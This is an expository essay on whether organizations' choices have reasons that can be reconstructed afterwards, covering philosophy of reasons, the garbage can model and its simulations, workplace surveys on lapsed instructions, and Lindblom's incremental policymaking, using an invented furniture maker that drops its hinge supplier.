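# Do organizational choices have reasons that can be reconstructed?

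## What is being asked for when someone asks an organization for its reason?

Customers, courts, journalists and employees often ask an organization why it did something. They usually expect the kind of answer a person could give, that someone weighed the options and chose this one for a particular reason. Several theories of organization hold that much of what organizations do results instead from timing, small steps and the interaction of many people, and that the reason being sought may therefore never have existed. Whether these theories are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what people mean when they ask for a reason.

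Suppose a furniture maker buys its hinges from the same small firm for nine years and then stops. The owner of the hinge firm writes to ask why, and at least three different kinds of reply would count as answers. The furniture maker could defend the change: "Your hinges cost a fifth more than the ones we buy now, and they are no better." It could report what somebody acted on: "Our head of purchasing had heard that you were about to go bankrupt." That report may be true even if the rumour was false. Or it could name a cause of the change: "Our new ordering software sorts suppliers by delivery time, and you are on page two." Perhaps nobody at the furniture maker ever held this against the hinge firm.

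A similar ambiguity appears in research on how business relationships end. Tähtinen and Havila (2013), in *Definitions of Business Relationship Ending*, reviewed 86 studies and found a confusing mix of terms, including "termination", "dissolution", "exit", "switching" and "divorce". A 2002 proposal reserved "termination" for cases where somebody deliberately ends the relationship and "dissolution" for the process of ending, whether or not anyone decided on it. The theoretical papers in the review had not adopted the proposal. The difference matters because treating every ending as a decision leaves out those where the need to trade simply lapses. Data can also obscure the difference. One measure that Tähtinen and Havila describe is whether an advertising agency named in a company's annual report one year is missing from the next year's report. This shows that the relationship ended, but not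 whether anyone decided to end it.

An *outcome* is what an organization ends up doing, whether or not anyone decided it. A *decision* is a commitment to act that identifiable people or agents made at an identifiable time. The hinge orders stopped, which is an outcome, but there may or may not have been a decision to stop them.

### Kinds of reason

Philosophers divide reasons for action into kinds that roughly match the three replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative* reasons, which favour an action; *motivating* reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on; and *explanatory* reasons, which explain the action but need not have favoured it or motivated the person who did it.

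Its example for the first two is a tax on sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for the Chancellor to introduce it, and it may also be the Chancellor's own reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the normative reason still exists but plays no part in her choice.

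Othello's case separates the other pair, the reason that motivates an act and the reason that explains it. He kills Desdemona because he believes, wrongly, that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but his belief in it explains the killing. While he deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona and what he thinks she has done, and hardly at all about his own state of mind. The head of purchasing who acted on a false rumour is in the same position. She would say that the hinge firm was failing, while a careful observer would say that she thought it was.

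On an influential view, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends, these labels mark different questions about reasons, not different kinds of reason. A lower price elsewhere might at once favour the switch, motivate the buyer and explain what happened. That is why asking "what was the reason?" causes so little confusion in ordinary life. Confusion arises when the questions have different answers, which is more likely with an organization than with a person. In an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tax story was about a government, some of whose members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. It is clear whose motive is in question when the story is about a single minister, but less clear that the shareholding members' motive is also the government's. Whether a group can have reasons of its own is itself disputed.

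For organizations, two narrower terms are useful. An *operative reason* is a consideration that a decider acted on and that helped produce the decision. An *official rationale* is the justification an organization states for an outcome, whether or not it was an operative reason. If the company writes to the hinge firm's owner that it "regularly reviews its supplier base to ensure value", that is an official rationale. It may match what the decider had in mind, it may cover up something less presentable, or there may have been no operative reason at all.

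### Reasons, causes and refusing the question

A *cause* is anything that helped bring an outcome about, including timing and routine, whether or not anyone treated it as a reason. The sort order in the ordering software is a cause. An operative reason, as defined above, is also a cause, though people have long argued over whether reasons are causes.

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons explain actions by causing them. His argument rests on the fact that someone can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one. For example, a person might have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but do it only because of the first. Davidson proposed that the first is the person's reason for vacuuming because it caused them to do it. Anscombe had taken the opposite view in *Intention* (1957): "A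 motive is not a cause at all." She held that to give a motive is to interpret the action by showing what sense it made to the person doing it.

Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that Anscombe also thought causal accounts fail because of "deviant" chains, in which the right mental states produce the right result by the wrong route. A buyer may want to drop the hinge firm, become flustered at the thought of telling its owner, and delete its account by mistake. Her wish caused the deletion, but she did not delete the account for a reason. Most philosophers have nevertheless followed Davidson in accepting a causal account. Whatever its standing in philosophy, a causal condition is useful for organizations. The members of a purchasing committee could list half a dozen points in favour of almost anything they did, and whoever asks for the reason usually wants to know which of them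 counted at the time.

Anscombe's definition of intentional action bears more directly on organizations. On her account, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of "why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She noted that a person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that," by saying the movement was involuntary, like the jerk a body sometimes gives on falling asleep, or by giving only a cause.

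Anscombe and O'Brien disagree about whether the answer "for no particular reason" accepts the question "why?" Anscombe thought it does, just as "none" accepts the question of how much money someone has in a pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rejects the comparison. "How much?" does not presuppose that there is any money, but "why are you raising your hand?" does presuppose a reason, so "no reason" corrects the questioner's mistake. On either reading, someone who answers "no reason" knew what she was doing, unlike someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that."

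Someone can also know what she is doing under one description but not under another. In Singh's example, a man sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. He can say why he is spraying the lawn, but if asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only be surprised.

Something similar could have happened at the furniture maker. A designer chose a thinner cabinet door, which takes a different hinge. A warehouse clerk raised the minimum order to save on handling. A buyer, covering for a colleague on leave, reordered from the top of the list on her screen. Each of them can explain their own decision, but if asked why they dropped the hinge firm, they would say they had no idea they were doing so.

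### Three situations that look alike from outside

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) write in *Opening up Decision Making* that researchers who study organizations tend to start with an action, such as the purchase of a computer, and assume that an identifiable moment of commitment came before it. Langley and colleagues also take "decision" to mean commitment to action, but they object that action can happen without such a commitment. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks without anyone deciding that it should, and the law recognizes murders that nobody planned. Their business examples fall into three groups that an outsider can easily confuse.

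Sometimes there was a reason, but there is no record of it. Chester Barnard, an executive who became one of the first theorists of management, remarked that most executive decisions "produce no direct evidence of themselves". A document can also mislead. Langley and colleagues imagine a company whose board minutes record the decision to build a factory, when the owner-president had made up her mind six months earlier while visiting the site. In the hinge case, the head of purchasing heard the rumour, acted on it, wrote nothing down and has since retired. The owner's question has a true answer, but there may be no way to find it.

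In other cases there were reasons, but the people deciding did not share them. A General Motors executive quoted by Langley and colleagues often could not tell when the company had made a decision. He did not remember votes. Usually someone would summarize a developing position, and the others would nod or state their own terms for going along. Suppose the hinge firm came up at such a meeting. Finance wanted fewer suppliers, the designers wanted a hinge that closes softly, and the plant manager was tired of late deliveries. If they all agreed to drop the firm, a letter giving only one of these reasons would misstate why the others agreed.

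Some outcomes come about without anyone having had a reason for the outcome as a whole. According to a story that went round Europe, the top managers of a large car company hired consultants to find out who in the firm had "decided" to introduce a major new model. It is only a story, and Langley and colleagues allow that somebody may really have decided, but they also describe how a new car could appear without anyone deciding on it. One person makes a clay model of a speculative design, another sees what it would mean for the engineering, and thousands of smaller choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising follow. The designer, the clerk and the buyer at the furniture maker produced an outcome in the same way, on a smaller scale.

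That last situation, in which no one had a reason for the outcome, is the subject here. It means only that no one weighed the outcome itself, for or against. The outcome still had causes, and the people involved may have acted sensibly throughout, each for reasons that concerned their own part.

The hinge firm's owner would find the three cases hard to tell apart. The orders stop, a polite letter arrives, and people shrug when the owner asks further questions. They may shrug because nobody remembers the reason, because nobody can speak for the others, or because there never was a reason. A missing document is weak evidence for any of these, and the factory minute shows that even a surviving document may not establish which is true.

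The owner needs a *reconstruction*, an account made afterwards, from evidence, of how and why an outcome came about. A handbook chapter, *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, likens a company's board to a historian who reads an outcome as the result of a series of decisions, although the people involved seldom saw them as separate choices. That reading may be correct, but the evidence has to support it, and a reconstruction can be complete without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes her example of a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his own list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in that list. A reconstruction is like the detective's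 list because it is wrong if it doesn't match what happened. Official rationales often look like the shopper's list, written to guide the action, though someone may have written them afterwards.

All of this also applies to an *AI-run organization*, in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the choices, under human owners or overseers. An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. If the furniture maker were an AI-run organization, one agent might handle design changes, another set order sizes and a third place the orders. Their messages could be kept in a log that the hinge firm's owner might ask to see, but the log might not contain a reason for dropping the hinge firm.

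### The textbook picture of choice

The expectation that an organization has a reason for what it does rests on a model of how choices are made. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) describes this model for governments and calls it the "rational policy model". It treats the nation as a single decision-maker with one set of goals, one set of perceived options and one estimate of the consequences of each. The nation chooses the option whose consequences rank highest by its goals. Formally, if *p*(*c* | *a*) is the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that option *a* leads to consequence *c*, and *u*(*c*) is the value it places on that consequence, it chooses the option with the largest sum of *p*(*c* | *a*) × *u*(*c*) over all consequences. An option is less likely to be chosen if its consequences become worse or its benefits become less likely. Under this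 model, the question "what was the reason?" always has an answer, because the goals and the estimates together are the reason.

People also use the model in reverse, inferring from a nation's action that it must have had some goal that the action served best. Allison gives the example of American observers in the 1960s who wondered what single objective could explain why the Soviet Union deployed a costly anti-missile system while its relations with the United States seemed to be improving. He pointed out that this question arises only for someone who already assumes that both came from one chooser with consistent purposes. The owner of the hinge firm reasons the same way when he concludes that the furniture maker must have wanted something cheaper. The inference is reasonable if there was a single chooser, but people who reason this way will arrive at a goal even if there wasn't.

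The answer also depends on which alternative the asker has in mind. Allison treated a "why" question as a request to explain why one state of the world came about rather than another. Someone who asks "why did you stop ordering?" may want to know why you stopped rather than ordered less, or why you stopped now rather than a year ago.

Allison thought the model was a productive shorthand that hides as well as reveals, and he wanted other models used alongside it. Herbert Simon, whose work shaped the study of organizations from the 1950s on, had already loosened its demands, since real decision-makers lack complete information and cannot find the best possible option. But as Langley and colleagues observe, Simon kept the orderly sequence of diagnosing a problem, developing possible solutions and choosing one. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) attacked the sequence itself in *A Garbage Can Model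 of Organizational Choice*. They wrote that it may be convenient to imagine that an occasion for choice leads to alternatives, then to a study of their consequences, then to an evaluation against objectives and finally to a decision, but that this is "often a poor description of what actually happens". In the model they offered instead, what an organization decides depends heavily on which problems, solutions and people happen to be around when an occasion for choosing comes up.

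## Can an organization choose without solving the problem at hand?

Cohen and colleagues based their model on seven studies of universities, where people often made decisions without making much progress on the problems that seemed to go with them. This differs from the usual view of a choice as the answer to a problem, as when a company finds another supplier because deliveries are late.

Cohen and colleagues used the term *organized anarchy* for an organization, or part of one, with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and shifting participants. Each of these features removes something that the textbook picture of choice needs. If the members' goals are vague or contradict each other, there is no agreed way to rank consequences. Cohen and colleagues thought such an organization discovers its preferences by acting more often than it acts on them. If nobody understands how the work produces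 its results, nobody can estimate what an option will lead to, and people fall back on trial and error. If participants come and go, the organization has no single chooser whose goals and estimates could be the reason for a choice. Cohen and colleagues thought every organization is like this part of the time, though not in everything it does, and that this is most visible in public and educational organizations.

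"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" replaces the textbook sequence with four streams that flow more or less independently. *Problems* are whatever people inside or outside the organization want dealt with, from pay to family troubles to the state of the world. *Solutions* are things someone is offering, and they can exist before anyone has found a problem for them. A computer, for example, may be on offer before anyone thinks of using it for the payroll. *Participants* come and go, largely because of other demands on their time. *Choice opportunities* are occasions that call for a decision, such as a contract to sign, a post to fill or money to spend. The choice opportunity is the "garbage can" of the title. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they currently have, and the contents depend on what other cans are available and how quickly someone empties them.

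### How the simulation works

Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer program to find out what such a process would do. The program simplifies the theory a good deal. It replaces separate solutions with a *solution coefficient* between 0 and 1 that scales down the effort people put in. Problems differ in when they arrive and which choices they can become attached to, and people differ in how much energy they have and which choices they may work on.

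Three rules connect these elements. Under the rule for adding energy, a choice requires as much energy as all the problems attached to it combined. In each period, the people working on the choice contribute their energy multiplied by the solution coefficient, and these contributions accumulate. Once their total is at least as large as the energy required, the organization makes the choice and solves any problems still attached to it.

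Each person puts energy into at most one choice per period. Of the choices open to them, they pick the one that was closest to a decision at the end of the previous period, meaning the one with the smallest deficit, *R* − *E*. The program attaches problems by the same rule, moving each problem in every period to the accessible choice with the smallest deficit.

The simulation records when the organization makes a choice and which problems that choice solves, but it does not include any options to choose between, such as competing suppliers.

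Under these rules, an organization can make a choice in three ways. In a decision by *resolution*, people work on the problems attached to the choice until they have spent enough energy to solve them. In a decision by *oversight*, a choice comes up while the problems are attached to other choices, and people make it quickly without attending to any problem. In a decision by *flight*, attached problems delay a choice for some time until they move to another choice, and the organization then makes the original one.

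Flight is the least familiar of these, so here is an invented example with the simulation's numbers. The furniture maker has to approve its list of suppliers for next year. Two problems are attached to the choice, late deliveries of hinges and a quarrel between the purchasing and design departments. Each requires 2.2 units of energy, so *R* is 4.4. Three managers work on the list. Each has 0.55 units per period, which a solution coefficient of 0.6 reduces to 0.33, so together they add 0.99 per period. If nothing else came up, they would approve the list in the fifth period, when *E* reaches 4.95, and both problems would be solved.

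After two periods, however, when *E* is 1.98 and the deficit is 2.42, the company starts to discuss the layout of a new warehouse. No problems are attached to that choice yet, so it is closer to a decision, and both problems move there. This is plausible, since late deliveries can be a matter of storage space and departments can disagree about a warehouse too. The supplier list now requires no energy and 1.98 units have already gone into it, so the company approves it, although the hinges still arrive late.

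### What the runs produced

Every run had 20 periods, 10 choices, 10 decision-makers and 20 problems, with a solution coefficient of 0.6 throughout. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten periods.

Cohen and colleagues varied four features of the organization, with three settings for each. The first was the load, or the energy each problem required. The second was the access structure, which determines which problems can reach which choices. With *unsegmented* access, any problem can reach any choice. With *hierarchical* access, only important problems can reach important choices, and with *specialized* access, each problem can reach only one choice. The third was the decision structure, which set similar limits on which people could work on which choices. The fourth was whether important people had more energy than the others, less, or the same. They ran each of the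 81 combinations with four different orders of arrival for the choices and problems, for a total of 324 runs.

On average, the simulated organizations left only 1.0 of their 10 choices unmade, but 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. The decision-makers had enough energy to solve every problem, with 66 units of effective energy over the 20 periods. Solving them all would have taken 22 units under a light load, 44 under a moderate one and 66 under a heavy one. Even under a light load, when they had three times the energy they needed, only 55% of the choices solved a problem.

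The share of choices that solved problems depended heavily on the access structure:

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access does best because a problem that can reach only one choice cannot move to another. The overall figure of 40% is slightly too high because Cohen and colleagues counted a choice as a resolution even if some of its problems had left and people solved only the rest.

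Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In organizations with a hierarchy of access or of decision-making, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of the important choices that arrived early and 65% of those that arrived late, compared with 54% and 60% of unimportant choices. Cohen and colleagues connected this with how important choices in complex organizations often seem to just happen.

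They also applied the model to universities that run short of money, by guessing how a shortage would change the load and the structures. For large, rich universities, the share of decisions that solve problems fell from 68% to 21% early in the shortage and later recovered to 65%. They joked that if the model was right, magazines in the next decade would run articles about how President X took over university Y and guided it to "peace" and "progress". Nothing in the simulation corresponds to a president's skill, and the recovery comes entirely from changes in load and structure. This matters to anyone who wants to know why an organization did well or badly, because a journalist who interviewed the president would probably still come away with a reason for the recovery.

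### What reason each kind of choice leaves behind

A decision by resolution is the kind most likely to have a reason that can be reconstructed. People worked on a problem until they could make the choice, so that problem is at least a good candidate for the reason they acted on. If the furniture maker's managers had spent five periods on the late deliveries and then approved a list without the hinge firm, "your deliveries were late" would be a fair answer to the firm's owner. It might still be incomplete, because the quarrel between the departments was attached to the same choice.

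When a choice is made by oversight, little can be reconstructed beyond the occasion for it. The list was due, so somebody signed it. That person may have had a reason to sign quickly, such as having other work to do, but that reason has nothing to do with hinges.

When a choice is made by flight, even accurate minutes can suggest the wrong reason for it. In the hinge firm's case, the managers discussed late deliveries at two meetings, then took that problem elsewhere before approving a list that left the firm out. The firm may be missing only because a clerk drew up the list from the ranking in the ordering software. But if the firm's owner obtained the minutes, he would find two meetings about late deliveries followed by the approval, and he would naturally conclude that the company dropped him because of the deliveries.

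The people involved may still have had reasons, and somebody may have had an excellent one for leaving the hinge firm off. The simulation cannot show why a company picked one option over another, because its simulated choices contain no options. It does show that "they were discussing X, and then they chose Y" is weak evidence that they chose Y because of X.

### Lockstep

For almost thirty years, few people looked closely at how well the verbal theory matched the program. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its agents move in lockstep. They concluded that the program and the theory are incompatible, and they thought the theory was too weak a foundation for scientific progress in any case.

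The lockstep follows from the rules for allocating energy and attaching problems. If every choice is open to everyone, all the people go to the choice with the smallest deficit, and the program sends the problems there by the same test. People and problems therefore always meet in this version of the program, whereas in the theory outcomes depend on which of them happen to meet.

When the problems leave a choice, the people leave too, but the energy they have spent stays behind. The program then makes the choice with no problems attached and nobody present, as Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* and Bendor and colleagues also pointed out. In the supplier list example, the three managers would have followed the problems to the discussion of the warehouse, and the list would have been approved with nobody in the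 room. Some of what the program counts as decisions by flight are therefore not decisions, because nobody is there to commit to anything.

Replying for the original team in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) wrote that the critics' proposals for rescuing the theory were alien to its spirit and rested on a narrow idea of what political science is worth doing. Fioretti and Lomi report that he also defended the program's design because it conveys how members of an organization move from one choice to the next and keep meeting the same problems. Fioretti and Lomi accept that this happens in organizations but object to building it into the program. Cohen and colleagues had listed it among the simulation's results, and a simulation is not evidence for something its rules guarantee.

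The lockstep is a bigger problem for some organizational structures than for others. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, rebuilt the simulation so that its steps were visible. In unsegmented structures, where earlier researchers had assumed timing mattered most, decision-makers moved together and the combinations did not change. Timing did matter in hierarchical structures. The 86% figure for important choices comes from organizations with a hierarchy, so the lockstep objection weakens it less than it weakens the results for unsegmented structures.

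The program has other faults. In *On the phenomenon called “yarisugoshi”*, a paper about Japanese workplaces, Takahashi notes that the original code could not properly detect resolution, oversight and flight. The percentages for these three styles are therefore less reliable than the counts of unmade choices and unsolved problems, which do not depend on telling the styles apart. A spreadsheet version, the Computational Model Library's *Garbage can model Excel reconstruction 1.3.0*, was also unstable under a heavy load when neither access nor decision-making was segmented.

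### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi thought the criticisms were serious and wrote a new program that stays closer to the verbal theory. Participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities all wander at random over a grid. If a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the result is a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it when their combined ability, weighted by the quality of the solution, exceeds the problem's difficulty. Otherwise they are stuck until an opportunity carries the problem away. The standard runs had 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems, and every problem needed at least two participants.

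Five of the eight original findings held up. Oversight was more common than resolution, harder problems made the organization less efficient, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, participants kept meeting the same problems, and the most important opportunities were the least likely to solve any problems. In one set of runs, about 63% of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with about 13% of their encounters with opportunities and 16% with solutions. Nothing in the new program forces participants and problems to move together, which answers the objection to the finding about repeat encounters.

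Three findings did not hold up: that important problems get solved first, that organizations mostly fail to make their most and least important choices, and that the effects of the different structures cannot be separated.

The result about oversight is very stable in the new program, but its explanation is rather simple. Oversight requires three things to land on the same square, while resolution requires four, and the fourth must not be too difficult. When everything moves at random, oversight is bound to be more common. Real people do not move at random, because they remember which problems they have seen and call meetings to deal with them. Fioretti and Lomi acknowledge that their model's agents have no memory and form no expectations. The finding about important opportunities has a similar explanation. Everyone has access to the unimportant ones, so more problems and more people meet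 there.

Some of the critics later built their own models. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) describes three in which people have preferences, have limited attention and sometimes make mistakes. Behaviour can be chaotic in the short run, but the longer-run pattern of choices is predictable from how much people's preferences conflict, what they attend to and how often they err. In one of the models, timing creates its own order, but only when people's preferences also impose some order. If real organizations are like this, timing and reasons both shape choices, and an explanation that mentions only timing is incomplete.

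### People in place of the program

All these models assume some rule for how people decide where to put their effort. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested the original rule by replacing the simulated decision-makers with people. They recruited 64 people in Odense and Venice and divided them into 16 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of ten periods, and in each round 8 choices and 16 problems arrived. Each choice appeared on a screen as a box, with one bar for the energy it required and another for the energy the group had spent on it. In every period each player picked one box to work on, without knowing what the others would pick. Players could work on any choice, but the problems had hierarchical access, to keep the problems from all moving together. The more problems a group solved, the better its chance of winning 14 euros.

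Knudsen and colleagues compared the groups with the original rule, run on the same scaled-down organization, and also with simulated agents that picked boxes at random:

| | People | Original rule | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 16) | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made (of 8) | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Choices made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

The groups made slightly more choices and solved slightly more problems than the simulation with the original rule, and the share of flight and oversight did not differ significantly. Individual players were less like the simulated agents. When they had at least two choices, they followed the original rule 57% of the time and did the opposite, going to the choice with the largest deficit, 34% of the time. They did not improve over the ten rounds. Interviews afterwards suggested that players who were trying to adapt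 had confused the others, who changed their own behaviour in response.

Surprisingly, random agents solved twice as many problems as people who were trying to solve them. The problems in this version required a lot of energy, and agents who always head for the easiest choice rarely stay with a hard one. In further simulations, groups with more members who always went for the hardest choice solved more problems.

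The experiment is more useful than the simulations for studying reasons because its players were people whose aims are known. They all wanted to solve problems, and their interests did not conflict. A player could have given a sensible reason for a particular move, such as "that one was nearly finished". Yet most of the groups' choices solved no problems, and no player had any reason to want that.

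The experiment has limits as evidence about organizations. The program still moved the problems according to the original rule, so the experiment tested only how people allocate their effort. The players also had a clear goal and stayed in a fixed group, while an organized anarchy has unclear goals and shifting participants. Finally, the players were four strangers who could not talk to each other, whereas colleagues in a purchasing department can agree on what to finish first.

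### Evidence from workplaces

Glynn, Greve and Rao observe in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* that research on the garbage can has relied more on computer simulations than on studies of actual organizations. Takahashi's surveys are an exception. Takahashi spent five years looking for a way to ask employees whether decisions by flight happen in real companies, and settled on the Japanese word *yarisugoshi*, which means letting something troublesome go past, as a ship waits out a storm in harbour. The survey question was whether instructions sometimes fade away while the employee lets them go past.

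Companies refused for years to include a survey question about ignoring a superior's orders. A manager at one large firm said this must not happen, and people from a railway company said it would cause accidents. When six firms took part in 1991, 66.3% of 907 white-collar employees answered yes, including more than half of those at each of two railway companies. Over the ten years to 2000, 53.4% of 8,491 people in 40 companies answered yes.

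A yearly survey of all staff at a transport company from 2004 to 2015 gives some idea of the cause. The share who answered yes ranged from 49% to 57%. In 2008 it rose by about 5 percentage points across the company and by about 8 in the delivery division, which had just taken on deliveries to convenience stores. It did not rise in the offices, which the new work did not affect. This fits the original simulation, in which flight and oversight were more common under moderate and heavy loads than under a light one.

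Queueing theory offers one explanation. In the model that Glynn and colleagues use, problems arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each of *c* problem-solvers can deal with them at an average rate μ. If λ reaches *c*μ, the queue grows without limit, and delays become severe well before that. With a single problem-solver, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is 1/(μ − λ). For a buyer who can handle ten problems a week, that average is half a week if eight arrive each week, but two weeks if nine and a half arrive. Glynn and colleagues then let the organization drop problems that have waited too long. This makes waiting times shorter and more predictable, but the organization solves fewer problems. Their example is a telephone operator, paid by the number of calls, who seems to cut off a difficult caller by accident.

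The operator has a good reason for cutting the caller off, and so do most of Takahashi's employees. At the company where the figure was highest, 81.1%, employees said they got conflicting instructions from different superiors, had too much to do, or thought the instruction unimportant. Some said their boss was incompetent. In a software department, managers gave their highest ratings to subordinates who set their own priorities, even when this meant letting some instructions lapse. In the simulation, by contrast, flight occurs when a problem moves away without anyone intending it. An employee who lets an instruction lapse acts for a reason but will seldom write it down, especially at a company whose managers insist that such things do not happen.

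Another limitation is that the surveys measure how many people say decisions by flight sometimes happen to them, not how many decisions come about that way. Someone who lets one instruction in a thousand lapse could truthfully answer yes.

Open-source software projects, where volunteers come and go as they please, provide better evidence on how people and problems meet. In *Organized Anarchies and the Network Dynamics of Decision Opportunities*, Lomi, Conaldi and Tonellato (2012) followed 135 contributors to one project and the 719 bugs reported during the study period. According to Glynn and colleagues' summary, a core group worked among a larger number of people who moved around, difficult bugs attracted fewer programmers, and bugs that already had many programmers attracted more. That last finding looks a little like the herding in the 1972 program, though here it came from people's own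 behaviour. Lomi and colleagues also found stable local patterns in who worked on what, although nobody was directing the work. But they picked the project because it resembled an organized anarchy, so the study is little evidence of how common organized anarchies are.

No study here measures how often ordinary organizations make choices without solving the problems attached to them. The 40% resolution rate is an average over 81 invented organizations, each given equal weight, and nobody knows how often real organizations resemble any of them. Cohen and colleagues wrote that their model could not fully describe any real system and called it a first step. The simulations and the experiment do show that an organization can make nearly all its choices, with everyone working hard and following a sensible rule, and still leave most of its problems unsolved. The hinge firm's owner therefore cannot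 assume that a choice was the answer to whatever people were discussing before they made it. He would need evidence that somebody was still working on that problem when the list went through.

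## What reasons does policymaking by small steps leave behind?

In the garbage can model, people often make a choice after the problem has moved elsewhere. An organization can also end up without a reason for what it does if people deal with each problem as it arises by making small changes to what they did before. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the late 1950s that most public policy is made this way, and that doing so is often sensible.

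Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, including full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one he would give up for another. He would then list every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to abolishing all public controls, compare them with the help of economic theory, and choose the one that attains the most value. Lindblom called this textbook approach to choice the "root" method.

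Alternatively, the administrator could try to keep prices level, perhaps with some thought for employment, and ignore most other values. He would think of a few policies, most of them familiar from past controversies, and predict their effects from what happened after similar small steps. One might offer steadier prices at some risk of unemployment, and another less steady prices at a lower risk. He would pick one, expect it to work only partly, and expect to repeat the process before long. Lindblom called this the method of *successive limited comparisons*, or the "branch" method, though most people know it as "muddling through".

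### Choosing the goal along with the policy

Under the branch method, the administrator decides how much unemployment he would accept for steadier prices at the same time as he chooses a policy. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, compares this with buying a car. The buyer would find it hard to say how he ranks speed, status and good looks, except by pointing to the car he bought and the ones he turned down. He may have started to care about good looks only while comparing cars.

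The buyer still had reasons for choosing this car over that one. But a ranking of goals inferred from his purchase only summarizes the purchase, so it cannot explain why he made it. The same is true of a government's priorities if officials discovered them by choosing policies.

The branch method also limits what officials examine. They compare policies that differ slightly from the present one, and examine only the differences between them. Suppose a department spent 100 million last year and a committee is deciding between 102 and 104 million. Its members may have good reasons for preferring 104, but they have not considered whether the department should have the first 100 million, so any reason for that amount would have to come from an earlier committee.

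Finally, people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. In the root method, a good policy is the best means to an agreed end. In the branch method, according to *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page on the article, the usual test is whether the analysts agree on the policy itself. Lindblom's example is a group that supports a sales tax although its members have quite different values and reasons. He thought it would be a mistake to make them settle their differences first. One legislator may want lower taxes for their own sake and another as a means to full employment, and they can vote together as long as nobody insists that they agree on which reason is right. If the law then opens with a statement of its purpose, some of its supporters may never have accepted that official rationale.

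### Five defensible steps

Here is an invented example of where this can lead. The owner of the hinge firm gives up asking why the furniture maker dropped him and applies to become a supplier again. He expects to sell about €60,000 worth of hinges a year. The company's rules for new suppliers, which also cover returning ones, have changed five times:

| Year | Change to the rules | Reason for the change |
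|---|---|---|
| 1 | New suppliers must pass a financial check | A supplier went bankrupt after taking a deposit |
| 2 | The check includes a visit to the workshop | A supplier with sound accounts had no fire exits |
| 3 | Only suppliers expected to sell at least €50,000 a year get a check; smaller ones are exempt | The visits were a burden on small firms and on the buyers |
| 4 | The payment software blocks any new supplier without a completed check | Buyers had been splitting large orders to avoid the check |
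| 5 | The threshold rises to €80,000 | Prices had risen and the inspector was months behind |

The owner cannot get a check because his sales would be too small, and he cannot get paid without one. In effect, the company now has a policy of never taking on small suppliers.

Each person who changed the rules could explain why they chose that rule over the previous year's, but nobody could explain why the company refuses small suppliers, because nobody ever considered refusing them. The owner can't find the explanation by adding up the five reasons either. The exemption in the third year was meant to help firms like his, and it began to hurt them only when somebody else changed the software. If the company told him that it "works only with financially sound and safe suppliers", it would be describing the first two steps accurately but leaving out the ones that keep him out.

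A buyer who had been there for all five changes might find nothing odd about the rules. Lindblom noticed a similar gap between officials and outsiders, which Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a summary for transport planners, illustrates with urban traffic control. Officials think about a policy in light of the steps that led to it. Outsiders don't know those steps, so each side can find the other's reasoning unsatisfactory even when both make sense. For the hinge firm's owner, a dated list of the changes would be more useful than a statement of policy.

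The policy could still acquire a reason later. If the managing director noticed the trap and left it in place because fewer suppliers meant less paperwork, the decision to keep the policy would have an operative reason, but that reason would not explain how the policy arose. Small steps can also be part of a plan. A purchasing director who wanted to get rid of small suppliers might have proposed all five changes, knowing that nobody would object to any of them. The list of changes would look the same, so small steps do not show that nobody intended the result.

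### Coordination without a coordinator

Policymakers who use the branch method ignore most consequences of their choices. Lindblom defended this on the grounds that somebody else will usually attend to what they ignore. In his example, a president and his advisers want to build many more highways for national defence, economic development and less congestion, and they give no thought to the owners of toll roads. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the toll roads speak up, and the two sides agree on changes without either having to adopt the other's values. Years later, church leaders notice that people go driving on Sundays instead of coming to church, and they look for ways to get them back. They can do this even if they never connect the lower attendance with the highway programme.

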